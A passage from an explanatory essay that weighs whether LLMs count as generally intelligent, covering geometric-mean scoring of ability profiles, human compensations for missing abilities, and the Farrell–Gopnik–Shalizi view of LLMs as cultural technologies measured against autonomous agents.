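When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0.5, Assistant A still gets 76 but B gets only about 61. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, and B gets 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (an earlier figure for its total) to 24%.

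The stricter number is less objective than it seems. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a small minimum score. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, which corresponds to a minimum of one millionth of full marks. A minimum of 1% would more than double the result, to about 39%, even though users wouldn't notice the difference between a system that remembers almost nothing and one that remembers one thing in a hundred.

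Requiring parity in every ability also sets a standard that many people don't meet. A blind professor would get no marks for vision and could score at most 90%. Hawking would have lost marks for speed, which includes reaction time and moving a pointer, though Chen and colleagues deny that speed defines intelligence. David Duffy, on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory, and doubts that such a condition takes away a person's general intelligence. He is surely right about the people, but GPT-5 scored 4 or less on five of the ten abilities, whereas a blind professor lacks only one.

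People also make up for what they lack. The professor reads Braille, and someone with a poor memory keeps a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues call the equivalent in AI "capability contortions", such as putting months of records into a prompt because the model can't store memories. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Their criticism is fair when a workaround fails, as they expect long prompts to do on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. But it is hard to see why a reliable workaround should count against a machine and not against the professor.

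Uneven strengths can therefore add up to general intelligence if "general" means a wide range of strong abilities, but not if it means matching an educated adult in every basic ability. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature commentary, similarly concludes that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another, because it sees human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities.

### Libraries, markets and agents

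Both definitions treat an LLM as an individual whose mind we can test, rather than as a store of information like a library. The Yale Review notes that giving an LLM an intelligence test already assumes this.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think the library is the better comparison. They argue in *Science* that LLMs are neither intelligent agents nor on the way to becoming them. Like writing, print and internet search, LLMs give people access to what other people have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi, one of the four authors, writing as CRS (2025), calls LLMs "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

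They also compare LLMs to markets and bureaucracies, which do more than store information. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can use without knowing those facts, but it leaves out a great deal, such as the harm from carbon emissions. An LLM similarly condenses a huge body of text, loses some of it, and lets people rearrange the rest, for example by turning a legal argument into plain language.

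Unlike the picture of an LLM as an individual mind, this view explains why LLMs know far more than any person and predicts that they will be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data, as GPT-4 was with rare ciphers. It also doesn't dismiss LLMs as unimportant, since print and markets have changed the world more than most individual minds have.

The comparison to a library fits agents less well. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. In March 2025 they judged that all artificial systems were very far from these capacities. GPT-6 Astra now does the first three in ARC-AGI-3, where it works out the rules of unfamiliar games that it could not look up in a library.

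An agent's ability to act for many hours does not by itself refute the view, because a tax office can pursue a case for months, and bureaucracies are among the view's own examples. But a tax office relies on clerks to read letters and make decisions, whereas when an agent works overnight on a company's software, no person makes the choices between the request and the result. The view's account of training also emphasises human text and human ratings, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model find methods that nobody wrote down, so its abilities need not all be condensed human knowledge.

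Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives. Today's agents pursue goals that people give them, and what an agent finds out overnight does not change its weights. But an agent can finish a project without motives, just as Chen and colleagues' oracle could answer questions without wanting to. Describing LLMs as cultural technology explains a good deal about where their abilities come from and how they may change society, but not how wide a range of tasks they can do. A system could draw nearly everything it knows from other people, as a well-educated adult does, and still have general intelligence.
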